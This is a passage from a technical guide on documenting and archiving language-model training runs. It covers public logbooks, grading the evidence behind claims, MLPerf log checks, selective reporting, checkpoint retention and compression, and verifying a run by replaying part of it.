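Meta set an early example in 2022 by publishing the day-to-day logbook for OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Anyone could read the logbook, while researchers had to request the weights. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* explains that these notes show how much compute and human effort the model required. In the same year, BigScience, an international research collaboration, published a similar log and training curves for its 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM.

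Outsiders have used the OPT records to work out costs that they couldn't have inferred from the model's size. According to sam.onl, the team restarted the run manually 35 times and cycled out more than 100 machines. A reader's notes, *OPT-175B*, estimate that the training job ran only 51.7% to 58.9% of the time. If the GPUs stayed reserved throughout, Meta paid for 1.7 to 1.9 times as many GPU-hours as the training used.

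Two current projects go further. The Allen Institute for AI releases training logs for its OLMo models along with the weights, code, data and many intermediate checkpoints. Marin started at Stanford University in 2024 and is now mainly the work of the non-profit Open Athena. According to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), Marin aims to share everything, including discussions and failed experiments. Its *Selected Experiment Reports* links experiments to a public discussion, a page of measurements and a one-line conclusion.

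Good records don't require a large staff. In 2025, the Marin project trained a 32-billion-parameter model in public, and on most days only one person kept the run going, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). Even so, Marin's retrospective gives the step at which each major change happened.

| Training step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18,500 | The team lost a quarter of its chips and cut the batch from 8,192 to 7,680 sequences, then restored it at step 21,010 on other hardware |
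| 56,400 | After repeated jumps in the loss, the team tightened the limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.2 |
| 72,200 | The team added a filter for unusually large updates, then accidentally switched it off between about 74,000 and 80,000 |
| 80,000 | The jumps became unmanageable and two rescue attempts failed, so the team changed the design of the attention layers and continued from the same weights, after which the jumps stopped |
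| 160,000 to 192,000 | The team completed a final phase of training and then abandoned it because of two faults in the data |
| 160,000 to 192,000 again | The team repeated the phase with different data and better shuffling, which produced the released model |

Readers can use this detail to check the total token count. Multiplying the steps by the batch sizes and by 4,096 tokens per sequence gives 6.437 trillion, the published figure. That figure excludes the short rescue attempts and the abandoned final phase of 1.074 trillion tokens. Marin used Google's TPUs, but on H100s at the August 2026 price used earlier, the abandoned phase alone would have cost about $750,000.

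The loss curves helped the team find one of the two data faults, which the final weights would not have revealed. Near step 190,000, the training loss shifted and did not return to its earlier level, while the loss on held-out text stayed the same. This suggested a change in the training data, but nobody had changed the mixture. The program ordered the examples with a formula that steps through the dataset at equal intervals, which can produce long stretches of similar text.

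The other fault was in the training data, which included test questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The team had already corrected its preparation code to leave out the file of test questions, but the cluster was still using an older saved copy of the data. A reviewer who looked only at the corrected code would have concluded that the data were clean. A manifest of the files the program read would have revealed the problem. The contamination lowered the score in the standard format, because the model had learned the questions in a different format. Repeating the phase raised the score from 54.7% to 69.1%.

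Retrospectives are easier to read than raw logs but weaker as evidence. Marin's retrospective on an earlier 8-billion-parameter model states that it was written after the run and may contain minor inaccuracies. An archive should therefore include the dated notes as well as the retrospective.

### Grading the evidence behind a release

Most releases have gaps, so it helps to state what evidence supports each claim. Shravan separates the LightningLM evidence into three layers. Public artefacts, such as the weights, identify the released models. The released code lets others run the same pipeline on their own data and machines. Internal evidence, made up of saved logs, checkpoints and session records, shows how the team made these particular models. Shravan also gives each major claim one of five grades.

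| Grade | What supports the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact | Released code and models | The model's architecture |
| Checkpoint | Values in a released checkpoint | The learned settings of a memory component |
| Log | A saved log or file of measurements | The training loss of 1.78 at step 5,161 |
| Transcript | Notes from a working session, with no surviving data file | One way of enlarging the model gave an almost random starting point |
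| Recollection | Somebody's memory | Sudden changes in the data mixture threatened to destabilise training |

The grades show which claims deserve less confidence. For example, nobody can now work out the exact mixture of data the model received, because the training program printed the source of each batch to the screen but did not save it. The team later found that a fixed number in the code had raised one group's share of the data to about 57% for part of the run, well above the intended share. The team began reducing that share at step 37,179.

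Shravan lists this correction with two other changes that people made during training, each with its step number. Someone who repeats the run from the configuration files alone would miss all three. The main weakness is that the published inventory of artefacts does not include the training logs. Outsiders can use the grades to see what kind of evidence exists, but they can't check the log-grade claims, including the headline loss.

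### Publishing curves without weights

Some teams can publish logs but not weights. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) compares 64 models trained from scratch, and each of the largest runs cost about $100,000. The weights are public for the 16 Transformers, the standard design for language models. The other 48 are linear models, which summarise earlier text in a fixed amount of memory. Allen-Zhu did not have clearance to release their weights, but published their training recipes, evaluation outputs and curves.

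Readers can use the curves to test several claims. Allen-Zhu found that adding a small component that mixes neighbouring tokens lowered the loss most for one type of linear model and least for another. The ranking was the same whether the loss was averaged over the last 25 billion tokens or the last 500 billion. Anyone who suspects these stretches are unrepresentative can download the curves and choose others.

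The curves don't allow new tests of the models, which is a serious limitation in this study. Allen-Zhu's main argument is that good scores on standard benchmarks can hide basic weaknesses. The linear models matched or beat Transformers on those benchmarks but could not reliably find a fact in a text of only 500 tokens. Another researcher who suspects a different weakness will have to retrain the 48 models to check for it.

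### How MLPerf checks training logs

In most research, nobody checks the logs before publication. MLPerf, a set of benchmarks from the industry group MLCommons, is an exception. It measures how quickly a computer system can train a model to a target quality, so the log is the main evidence for the result.

MLPerf provides a logging library that gives every participant's log the same format. Each submission has to pass a program that checks the description of the computer system, whether the log follows the rules, and how quickly the model learned. The last check is there because participants are supposed to win by doing the same training faster, not by making the task easier. Dell Technologies' *MLPerf Training introduction* explains that a model fails this check if it reaches the target in fewer epochs than the reference version allows.

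MLPerf also sets a minimum number of runs, so that one lucky run can't decide the result. In the round that Dell Technologies describes, the minimum was 40 for medical image segmentation, 10 for speech recognition and 3 for a large language model. These numbers depend on how much results vary, how often training reaches the target and how much each run costs, so the most expensive models can have the least protection against luck.

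MLPerf has separate rules on the source code needed for replication and on review of the submissions. According to its *Benchmark Suite Results*, MLCommons sometimes changes or invalidates published results and lists these changes in a public log. Some participants also help others repeat their results. For example, *Reproducing AMD MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission Result* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) gives step-by-step instructions for repeating AMD's.

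A research group can copy the most useful part of this system with little effort by writing a script that prevents a long job from starting until the code commit, seed, data manifest and settings are in the log.

### Selective reporting of runs

A complete log of one run can still mislead readers if the team ran ten and published the best. *Placement Is Free, Composition Is Not* describes a false result that its team nearly reported when comparing two ways of ordering the different kinds of layer in a model. With two seeds per version, the preferred order looked clearly better. With eight, the difference shrank to 0.16%, about a third of the minimum the team had set before running the last seeds. An archive with only the first two seeds would have supported the wrong conclusion.

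Reporting only the best of several runs raises the average result even when the runs differ only by chance. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three is 0.85 above it. Allen-Zhu's summary tables use the best score across three learning rates for the smaller linear models and two for the Transformers, which gives those linear models a slight advantage. Because the paper also lists each run separately, a reader can redo the comparison with equal numbers of runs. For its further experiments on hybrids of the two designs, the paper reports only that none reliably solved a two-step reasoning problem.

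If a team can afford only one large run, it can publish a prediction of the result first. Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026) reports that the project predicted a loss of 2.252 before training a 129-billion-parameter model, and that the finished run reached a lower loss. A dated prediction prevents the team from choosing its definition of success afterwards, but it does not show how many smaller experiments went into the forecast.

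Reviewers can also look for missing runs by comparing the reported total compute with the sum of the listed runs. If a paper reports 10,000 GPU-hours and its run table accounts for 4,000, the authors should be able to explain the rest. A gap in the job numbers may also point to an unlisted run, though on a shared cluster it may be another group's job.

### Lost logs and leaked secrets

Many teams send their logs to a commercial tracking service, which plots the curves and lets colleagues compare runs. Those logs can be lost if the service closes, as Neptune did on 6 March 2026 after OpenAI agreed to acquire it. Customers of the hosted version had three months to export their data, and Neptune warned them that exports could take days to weeks. According to Neptune's *Service shutdown overview*, the company then permanently deleted all the stored runs, metrics, logs and files. Any paper that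 linked to a Neptune page for its training curves has lost that evidence unless somebody exported it.

A tracking service is still useful during a run, but it should not hold the only copy of the logs. Marin's model page links to logs on Weights & Biases, another commercial tracker, so a permanent archive would need its own copy. The *Pramana* team uses the same tracker and also keeps log files beside its checkpoints. Exporting each run's log to a plain format such as CSV when the run ends takes little work and lets readers open the log without the original service.

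Before publishing a log, the team has to check it for secrets. Training programs often print their full command lines and settings, which may include passwords or access keys. Tübingen ML Cloud advises researchers never to put these in a code repository. If a key becomes public, the team should cancel it at once, since deleting the file doesn't remove the copies that others may have made.

Removing information by hand is unreliable. In the OPT logbook, Meta replaced the name of its cloud provider with general terms such as "cloud". As *OPT-175B* points out, a second logbook, for smaller models, mentions the same tools with "azure" in their names, which identifies the provider as Microsoft. This leak was probably harmless, but a similar oversight could expose a key or reveal a person's identity. A search for sensitive terms should therefore cover every file in the release, including file names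 and earlier versions.

Logs may also contain personal data, such as engineers' names, comments copied from a chat, or training examples printed during debugging. The team can replace names with roles and remove the printed examples, while keeping the step number of each change and the reason for it. It should mark each removal so that readers don't mistake it for a gap in the original record.

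## Choosing which checkpoints to keep

A team can see from a training log when a run went wrong, but they need a checkpoint to test the model as it was at that moment. Checkpoints are usually the largest files in an archive, so the team has to choose which ones to keep.

### Recovery copies and evidence

Most checkpoints exist so that a run can recover from a crash. The training program saves its full state at regular intervals and reloads the latest copy if a machine fails. Older copies have little use for recovery, so most programs keep the last few and delete the rest. *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (2026), a guide for users of supercomputers, recommends clearing temporary files automatically and keeping only what an audit or later reuse requires.

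A full recovery copy for a model with 167 billion parameters takes up about 2 TB, according to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), which describes the software for training the OLMo models. Nearly all of that is the weights and the optimiser's values, so leaving out the random-number state or the list of data files would save almost no space.

Automatic deletion can remove evidence about a training run. A common rule keeps only the checkpoints with the best validation scores. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) uses this rule. It is a sensible way to find a model to use, but it leaves a biased sample of the run, which nobody can use to study the periods when the model got worse. To prevent this, a team can choose the permanent checkpoints before the run starts and have the program write them to a folder that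 the deletion rule does not cover.

### A selection procedure

A team can choose the permanent checkpoints in this order:

1. Keep the exact weights behind every reported number, including every seed that contributes to an average.
2. Keep the start and end of each training stage, and any point where a reported experiment branched off from the main run.
3. Add intermediate checkpoints, spaced to suit the paper's claims.
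4. Keep full training states at a few of these points.
5. Recalculate the reported numbers from the archived copies before deleting anything else.

### The weights behind each number

The model that a team evaluates and releases is often not the last checkpoint of the run. The largest LightningLM model came from a routine save at step 5,161, although Shravan records that training continued to step 5,184. The developers of OLMo 2 7B and 13B made the final versions by merging weights from several branches, so *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) had to choose one branch to represent the late part of each model's training. A team that merges weights should archive both the merged model and all the weights that went into it.

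A checkpoint used to start a side experiment is also evidence. The LightningLM team compared ways of enlarging its 5-billion-parameter model using the checkpoint at step 88,981, then applied the best method at step 101,000. Someone would need both checkpoints to check the comparison and how the next model began.

Poor labelling can make a saved file useless, as in the audit of binding-affinity models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found that 10 of the 40 intermediate checkpoints for the BLOOM language models were byte-identical despite having different step numbers. Nobody could tell which step number was right, so the study discarded all 10. Comparing the files' hashes before release would have exposed the problem while the original team could still fix it.

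When a paper reports an average, one representative checkpoint is not enough to check it. *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint*, a September 2026 audit of models that had supposedly unlearned some of their training data, shows how much an average can hide differences between checkpoints. The models were image classifiers with batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network using a stored mean and variance. The training program updates these statistics separately from the weights, so a released file can combine new weights with out-of-date statistics.

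The auditors first confirmed that 263 checkpoints reproduced their published scores. For 221 of them, they then recalculated the stored statistics from the data the model was supposed to retain, without changing any weights, and measured accuracy again. They did this ten times per checkpoint with different samples. In 47 checkpoints, accuracy on the removed data rose by more than 1.2 percentage points every time. The auditors chose that threshold because it was the typical spread between seeds in the main release.

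One removal method showed no meaningful change on average, yet 8 of its 45 checkpoints crossed the threshold. Someone who tested only one of the 45 might have drawn the wrong conclusion about the rest. The practical consequences were smaller. Twelve checkpoints switched between passing and failing their release's test, but only two of these changes exceeded the shift that recalculation causes in models with nothing removed.

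The original and recalculated statistics are both defensible, and neither set is the correct one. But none of the releases included a record of how the statistics were produced, which would have taken one line. The finding applies only to models with batch normalisation, which language models generally do not use.

The audit took little compute. At the auditors' measured speed, ten passes over all 221 checkpoints would take about 138 hours on part of one A100 GPU, or about 37 minutes per checkpoint. The audit was possible because the original groups had released a separate checkpoint for each method, setting and seed.

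### Spacing the intermediate checkpoints

Models change fastest at the beginning of training, and evenly spaced checkpoints can miss those changes. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines the readout, the part of a language model that turns its internal state into a score for each possible next token. In the Pythia models, the readout reorganised between roughly steps 512 and 1,600 of 143,000 (0.4% to 1.1% of training). With 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, the first after the start would have come at about step 7,150, long after the change.

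He et al. needed several checkpoints around step 1,000, which ruled out most of the public alternatives to Pythia. Olmo 3 has none between steps 0 and 1,000 of its first stage, TinyLlama's first is at step 5,000, and SmolLM3's are 40,000 steps apart. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) left out BLOOM for a similar reason, as its checkpoints probably begin after the change under study.

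Logarithmic spacing, in which each interval is about twice as long as the last, solves this problem with few checkpoints. Ten cover steps 1 to 512, but the gaps become too wide later in the run. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) found in *Pythia* that after step 65,000, their larger models began to do better on questions whose terms were common in the training data. If they had kept doubling the intervals, they would have had no checkpoints between about steps 64,000 and 128,000, and could have placed the change only somewhere in the second half of training.

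| What the paper claims | Intermediate checkpoints to keep |
|---|---|
| The final model reaches a certain score | None beyond steps 1 and 2 of the procedure |
| An ability or structure appears early | Logarithmic spacing from the first update |
| Something changes gradually, or at an unknown time | Even spacing |
| A change made during training had an effect | Just before the change and at matching points afterwards, with and without it |
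| Averaging several checkpoints improves the model | Every checkpoint in the average |

Many projects need a mixture of exponentially and evenly spaced checkpoints. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* trained its own small models on 10 billion tokens each. It saved ten checkpoints between 500,000 and 256 million tokens, each at double the token count of the last, and then one every 500 million tokens.

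### When weights alone are enough

Weights alone are enough to run a model, examine its internal structure or average it with others. The main method used by He and colleagues needed only the readout weights from each checkpoint. Fine-tuning a model for a new task usually needs only the weights too, because the researcher starts a new optimiser.

Continuing the original run requires the optimiser state as well as the weights. A program that loads only the weights has to rebuild Adam's running averages from scratch. The loss may recover quickly, but the model will already have taken a different path. When the Kenyan speech-model team writes that version 7 "continues from" version 6, it means only that version 7 started from version 6's weights, with a new optimiser and possibly a different data order.

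| Use | What it requires |
|---|---|
| New tests, internal analysis, averaging | Weights |
| Fine-tuning for a new task | Usually weights |
| Partial replay | Full training state, and a later checkpoint or log entry for comparison |
| Changing one thing late in training and measuring the effect | Full training state |
| Resuming a reinforcement-learning run | Often the full training state and the stored experience |

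*SwaFlow* (Oba, Mizuki and colleagues, 2026) shows the value of saving full states. SwaFlow is a family of language models that learn to recover text from noise, and its standard training corrupts every part of each text. The models improved with size by some measures, but their answers to multiple-choice questions remained no better than chance. Oba and colleagues suspected that the models had never learned to use an uncorrupted prompt. They went back to the states saved at 1.9 trillion tokens and trained each size for another 100 billion tokens, leaving the beginning of about half the texts uncorrupted. The original runs, which had also continued to 2 trillion tokens, served as controls. The newly trained models used uncorrupted prompts much better, so the cause lay in the training method. Retraining all four sizes from the start would have required about 20 times as much computing.

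The public archive contains 386 full training states. The runs saved one every 20 billion tokens, but for most of training Oba and colleagues released only every second one. As a result, outsiders can use the archive to repeat an experiment that branched off at 400 billion tokens, but not one that branched off at 900 billion, which falls between two released states. The states also lack the random-number state, so a resumed run uses different random noise from the original.

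### Reuse in reinforcement learning

Sharing saved states can also spare other groups from repeating expensive training. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) argues that this should become normal practice in reinforcement learning. Researchers usually train every new agent from scratch, even when a good agent for the same task already exists. Training on the standard set of more than 50 Atari games, with five runs each, takes over 1,000 GPU-days. Repeating the training of AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, would cost several million dollars.

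Large projects already reuse their own work. OpenAI trained its Dota 2 agent over ten months and carried the weights forward each time it changed the code or the game environment. Agarwal and colleagues want outsiders to be able to reuse such work too, so they ask researchers to release trained agents along with at least the final replay buffer, which records the agent's recent observations, actions and rewards.

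Researchers tested QDagger, a method for training a new agent with the help of an existing one, on ten Atari games. The existing agent, or teacher, had trained on 400 million frames, which took a week on one GPU. The new agent, or student, was limited to 10 million frames and reached about 39% of the teacher's score when it learned from scratch. QDagger first trains the student on the teacher's replay buffer, partly by imitation. The student then learns from its own play while QDagger gradually reduces the teacher's influence. Of the six methods tested, only QDagger produced a student that overtook the teacher within the 10 million frames.

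The buffer contained a million steps, a hundredth of the data the teacher had trained on. It would take up about 7 GB before compression if it stored one small greyscale image per step, as is common for Atari agents. At the Google Cloud price used earlier, keeping it in Standard storage for ten years would cost about $16, far less than a week of GPU time.

The savings depend on someone else having already trained the teacher, and the choice of teacher affects the results. In one test, two teachers with similar scores produced students of different quality. Fair comparisons between methods therefore require the same saved teacher agent and data, although the methods ranked in the same order with both teachers.

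Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that results built on earlier computation are hard to reproduce from scratch. The teacher may itself have been trained from an older agent, and repeating every step could take more computation than training a new agent normally. They reply that researchers in language and vision already accept this when they build on pretrained models that almost nobody retrains. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but it leaves the teacher unchecked, and students can inherit its faults. An archive for this kind of work should identify every ancestor by its hash and keep those that are not already public, because if one is missing, readers have to take everything before it on trust.

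### A schedule for one run

The procedure can be applied to the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens. At 4 million tokens per update, the run takes 500,000 updates. Suppose the training data change at update 450,000 and the paper reports scores for an average of the last five evenly spaced checkpoints.

| What to keep | Updates | Files | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0 | 1 | 14 GB |
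| Early weights | 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512, then 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 | 14 | 196 GB |
| Evenly spaced weights | Every 10,000, including the end of each stage | 50 | 700 GB |
| The averaged model | None of its own | 1 | 14 GB |
| Additions that turn saved weights into full training states | 50,000, 150,000, 300,000, 450,000 and 500,000 | 5 | 420 GB |
| Weights for checking a partial replay | 1,000 after each of the first four full states | 4 | 56 GB |
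| Total | | 75 | 1.4 TB |

The comparison weights in the last row would cut the cost of a partial replay from about $6,100 to about $610 at the August 2026 price for H100s. The replay would need to repeat only 1,000 updates, instead of the 10,000 needed to reach the next evenly spaced checkpoint.

For crash recovery, the program might save a full state every 1,000 updates, or about every 28 minutes. Keeping all 500 states would take 49 TB. The schedule reduces this by 97%, which cuts the cost of ten years' storage from about $110,000 to $3,100 in Google Cloud's Standard class, or from $6,600 to $190 in its Archive class.

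At the Archive price, a well-funded team could keep everything for about 2% of the cost of the run. It would still need to mark the important files, because downloading all 49 TB once would cost about $7,800 more. For the 400-billion-parameter model, the same schedule reduces storage from 2,800 TB to 80 TB and the ten-year Standard cost from about $6.3 million to $179,000.

### Storing the differences

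Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so a team can save space by storing one in full and only the differences for the others. *Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots* (2025), which analysed more than 28 TiB of public checkpoints, notes that weights change less as training proceeds, leaving smaller differences to store. If the compression is lossless, the team can rebuild the original files bit for bit.

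The usual method compares two files bit by bit and records where they differ. This works poorly when a number crosses a boundary in its binary representation, because a small change can then flip many bits. In one 16-bit format, 1 and the value just below it differ in 11 of their 16 bits, much as 999 and 1,000 share no digits. *ULPack* (Ashok, 2026) avoids this by numbering the possible values in order and storing how many places each weight has moved. The program also uses the size of the old weight to predict how far it will have moved, so the differences take less space to encode.

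| Models | Number format | Compressed size, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Amber, 7 billion parameters | 16-bit | 47% |
| BLOOM, 176 billion | 16-bit | 51% |
| Pythia, 70 million to 12 billion | 16-bit | 64% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 32-bit | 71% |
| MultiBERTs, 110 million | 32-bit | 79% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion, during reinforcement learning | 16-bit | 4% |

The last row is low because fine-tuning of this kind makes tiny updates, and in a 16-bit file most weights don't change at all between checkpoints. Later checkpoints also compress better. For the smallest Pythia model in these tests, the share fell from 84% to 52% over the run. An older bit-by-bit method in *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) reached 38% on later Amber checkpoints.

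Saving BLOOM every 1,000 steps would take about 30 TiB, or about 15 TiB if compression halved the size of each checkpoint. Saving more often takes more storage even with compression. When Ashok cut the gap between BLOOM checkpoints from 10,000 steps to 5,000, the compressed size of each checkpoint fell from 57% to 53% of the original. With twice as many files, total storage would rise by about 85%.

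Ashok tested only the weights, not the optimiser's values, which make up most of a full training state, and tested BLOOM on only one part of each checkpoint. For the example schedule, compressing the evenly spaced weights to 57% would save about 300 GB, or about $670 over ten years in Standard storage. That is useful for a team with many runs but hardly worth the effort for a single run.

Storing differences also makes the files depend on one another. To rebuild the 50th checkpoint, a reader has to download and decode the 49 before it, and one damaged file makes every later one unreadable. Storing every tenth checkpoint in full limits both problems. The weights used to produce reported numbers should always be stored in full.

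### Lower-precision copies

Rounding weights to a shorter number format saves more space but loses the original values. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format of many large models, neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, so a weight that training has moved from 0.5 to 0.5001 is rounded back to 0.5. Rounding rarely matters for a model's overall score, but it can hide small changes between checkpoints from someone studying them, and it can reverse an answer when two options have almost the same probability.

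The number format used to run a model can matter too. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) ran all the Pythia models with 32-bit arithmetic because of a known problem with their 16-bit training format. Converting a 16-bit file to 32 bits avoids further rounding during the calculation but does not restore digits missing from the file.

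The archive should keep the evaluated weights in the format that produced the reported scores, and name that format. Files that should be equivalent may differ. According to *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, the main release of Pythia 1B is available in more than one file format, and only one of them matches the last training checkpoint. If a team also wants to offer a smaller version, it should evaluate both and publish the difference in scores.

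### What released series have made possible

Before Pythia, outsiders had few checkpoints to study. When Biderman and colleagues surveyed earlier model families in 2023, they found 30 checkpoints available for every model in GPT-Neo, eight in BLOOM, two in OPT and one in GPT-2. Pythia provided 154 for each of 16 models, with ten at doubling intervals early in training and the rest 1,000 steps apart. All 2,464 would take about 15 TB as 16-bit weights.

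All the Pythia models were trained on their data in the same known order, so researchers can connect a change in behaviour to the data a model had just been trained on. Biderman and colleagues used this to test whether a passage's position in training affects how likely a model is to memorise it, and found that it did not. They also retrained the last 7% and 21% of some runs with most pronouns changed to feminine ones, which reduced gender bias on a benchmark. Later additions to Pythia repeat training with other seeds. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) used pairs of these models to study which internal features two runs share when only the seed differs.

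The OLMo models let researchers test whether such findings hold for newer and larger models. The Interconnects post *Olmo 3*, by one of the developers, announces models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. A separate series of 37 checkpoints covers the first 36,000 steps of OLMo 2 1B's training, and *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used it to find when the model acquires certain kinds of information. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared the order in which nine models from the OLMo, Pythia and LLM360 families acquire abilities. OLMo also covers the later stages of training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) combined OLMo and Pythia with the Tülu models, whose developers released checkpoints from every stage of post-training.

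The largest of these collections is *DataDecide*, which Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) describe as a suite of more than 30,000 checkpoints from small models. They trained 1,050 models on 25 versions of the training data, at 14 sizes and with three seeds, to test whether small experiments can identify the best data for a larger model. Ranking the data versions by the results of models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted about 80% of the pairwise comparisons at 1 billion parameters.

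The intermediate checkpoints also showed that a partly trained model predicted which data was better as well as a fully trained smaller model that had used the same amount of computing. A team can therefore compare datasets partway through a run instead of waiting for it to finish. In *Meta Models* (2026), another group reused 19,124 checkpoints from 950 of the runs to test whether a model can predict another model's loss from its training settings.

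### How many checkpoints get used

The case against keeping so many checkpoints is that hardly anyone looks at most of them. Studies of Pythia usually sample the series:

| Study | Checkpoints used, out of 154 |
|---|---|
| *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* | 20 |
| *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) | 27 |
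| *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* | 29 |
| He and colleagues | 32 |
| *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) | 123 |
| *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) | 154 for the smallest model, 20 for a larger one |

Three of these studies, those with 20, 27 and 32 checkpoints, list every step they used. Together they cover 49 different checkpoints, leaving the other 105 unused. All three used the starting point, the ten early checkpoints, step 1,000 and the final checkpoint. They had few others in common, and 32 of the 49 appear in only one study. These differences look like a matter of convenience, since a study that sampled step 47,000 could probably have used step 43,000 instead.

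Download figures can't show how often people use each checkpoint. Hugging Face, which hosts most of these series, counts downloads for a whole repository by tracking requests for certain files, according to its *Models Download Stats*. Pythia's checkpoints for one model are all versions within one repository, so they share a total. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* states that its report on an organisation's own downloads does not record which versions people fetched. Even a separate count for each checkpoint would be hard to interpret. *The ATOM Report* (2026) points out that automated systems inflate download totals, while a large organisation may download a model once and use it heavily from its own copy.

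The sampling habits suggest that a team short of space should thin out the later checkpoints first. If Pythia had kept every checkpoint before step 1,000, one every 1,000 steps up to 10,000, one every 10,000 after that and the final one, it would have 35 per model instead of 154, and the collection would take up about 3.5 TB instead of 15 TB. Most of the studies in the table could have used slightly different steps. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* could not have, because it tests how far the course of training can be predicted and needs an unbroken series of checkpoints 1,000 steps apart.

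## Checking an archived run by replaying part of it

The storage schedule for the 7-billion-parameter model sets aside 420 GB to turn five checkpoints into full training states, so that a checker can replay part of the run. Even an honest replay usually ends with slightly different weights from the original, so the checker has to tell harmless differences from signs of a false record.

### Why the same recipe gives different weights

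Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of nearly every calculation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the answer. If a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The same happens with 32-bit floating-point numbers, where 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 gives 16,777,216 from left to right but 16,777,218 if the two 1s are added first.

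A GPU splits each long sum among thousands of parallel units and combines the partial sums in an order that depends on the chip. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes several other ways the order can change. Spreading the work over a different number of GPUs changes where the sums are split. Some programs let each unit add to a shared total as soon as it is ready, so the order can differ between two runs on the same machine. Others time several versions of an operation and choose the fastest, which may be a different one next time.

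Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, list further causes:

| Cause | What differs |
|---|---|
| Combined operations | Some programs round a × b + c once, others round after the multiplication and again after the addition |
| Numbers very close to zero | Apple GPUs replace them with zero, while NVIDIA GPUs keep them by default |
| Random-number generators | The same seed gives different sequences on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU |
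| Data loading | Changing the number of GPUs changes the order of the batches |

Programmers can fix some of these differences in software, but the circuits that multiply matrices also differ between GPU designs. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that programmers can see only part of how these circuits handle numbers, which makes an exact match hard.

Differences between a run and its replay start in the last digit and grow, because each update begins with the weights that the previous one produced. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) measured this on a small image classifier. As a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models, the replay's error was about 0.001 after one step and 0.96 after a whole run, even though the replay used the same starting weights and batches. PyTorch's deterministic settings reduced the whole-run error to 0.57, but they slowed training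 and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. A replay should therefore cover a short interval.

Newer number formats can make the problem worse. When Rhyner and colleagues split a language model across four GPUs instead of two, 18 times as many predicted tokens changed with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Evaluation scores can vary for the same reason. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a 7-billion-parameter model whose accuracy varied by up to nine percentage points depending on the batch size and the number and generation of GPUs.

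### Repeatable on one machine, or on any machine

A program is repeatable if it gives the same bits every time on the same machine with the same software. Most machine-learning frameworks have a setting for this. Rhyner and colleagues report that it adds only about 2% to the running time in Megatron Core, a library for training large models. Bitwise reproducibility across machines is a stronger property, which a repeatable program may lack. Repeatability helps a team debug its own run, but a reader who opens the archive in five years will probably have different hardware, so repeatability alone won't guarantee them the same bits.

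For Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues forced every machine to add in the same order and round in the same way, so that all of them would produce the same bits. Rhyner and colleagues instead avoid most of the rounding. The product of two 4-bit numbers has very few digits, so a 32-bit total can often hold the sum of such products exactly, and an exact sum is the same in any order. In their tests, 99.2% of matrix multiplication results were exact. Their system checks whether a result is certain to be exact and recalculates it more carefully if not.

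An 8-billion-parameter model trained for 200 steps reached identical training states on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. Across three models, the method increased the time per step by 12% to 61% for larger inputs and by 15% to 77% for smaller ones. This is far less overhead than Open-1B's approach adds, but the method works only for training with 4-bit numbers, and 200 steps is a short test.

### How a partial replay works

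1. The checker chooses an interval between two saved points and confirms that the files match their published hashes.
2. The checker loads the full training state from the start of the interval.
3. The data manifest and data order are used to rebuild the same batches in the same sequence.
4. The training code runs to the step of the next checkpoint, with the archived settings and any change that the log records in that interval.
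5. The checker compares the resulting weights with the archived ones, and the loss at each update with the log.

If the run is bitwise reproducible on the checker's hardware, the two sets of weights should have the same hash, and even one wrong bit means that something differs. Otherwise the checker needs a measure of how far apart they are. *SciCheck*, the verification framework for small networks, uses

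e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

where w is the starting weights, w′ the archived end weights and ŵ the end weights from the replay. The bars mean the distance between two sets of weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. An exact match gives 0. If somebody skipped the training and saved the starting weights again as the end weights, e is 1.

The checker also has to decide how large an error to accept. In *SciCheck*, the verifier replays intervals from a run of their own and sets the limit at ten times the largest error. For one type of network, the limit ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 because the GPU's arithmetic varied so much. As a result, one false interval, in which the trainer had computed only 35 of the 50 steps, passed with an error of 0.58 against a limit of 0.65.

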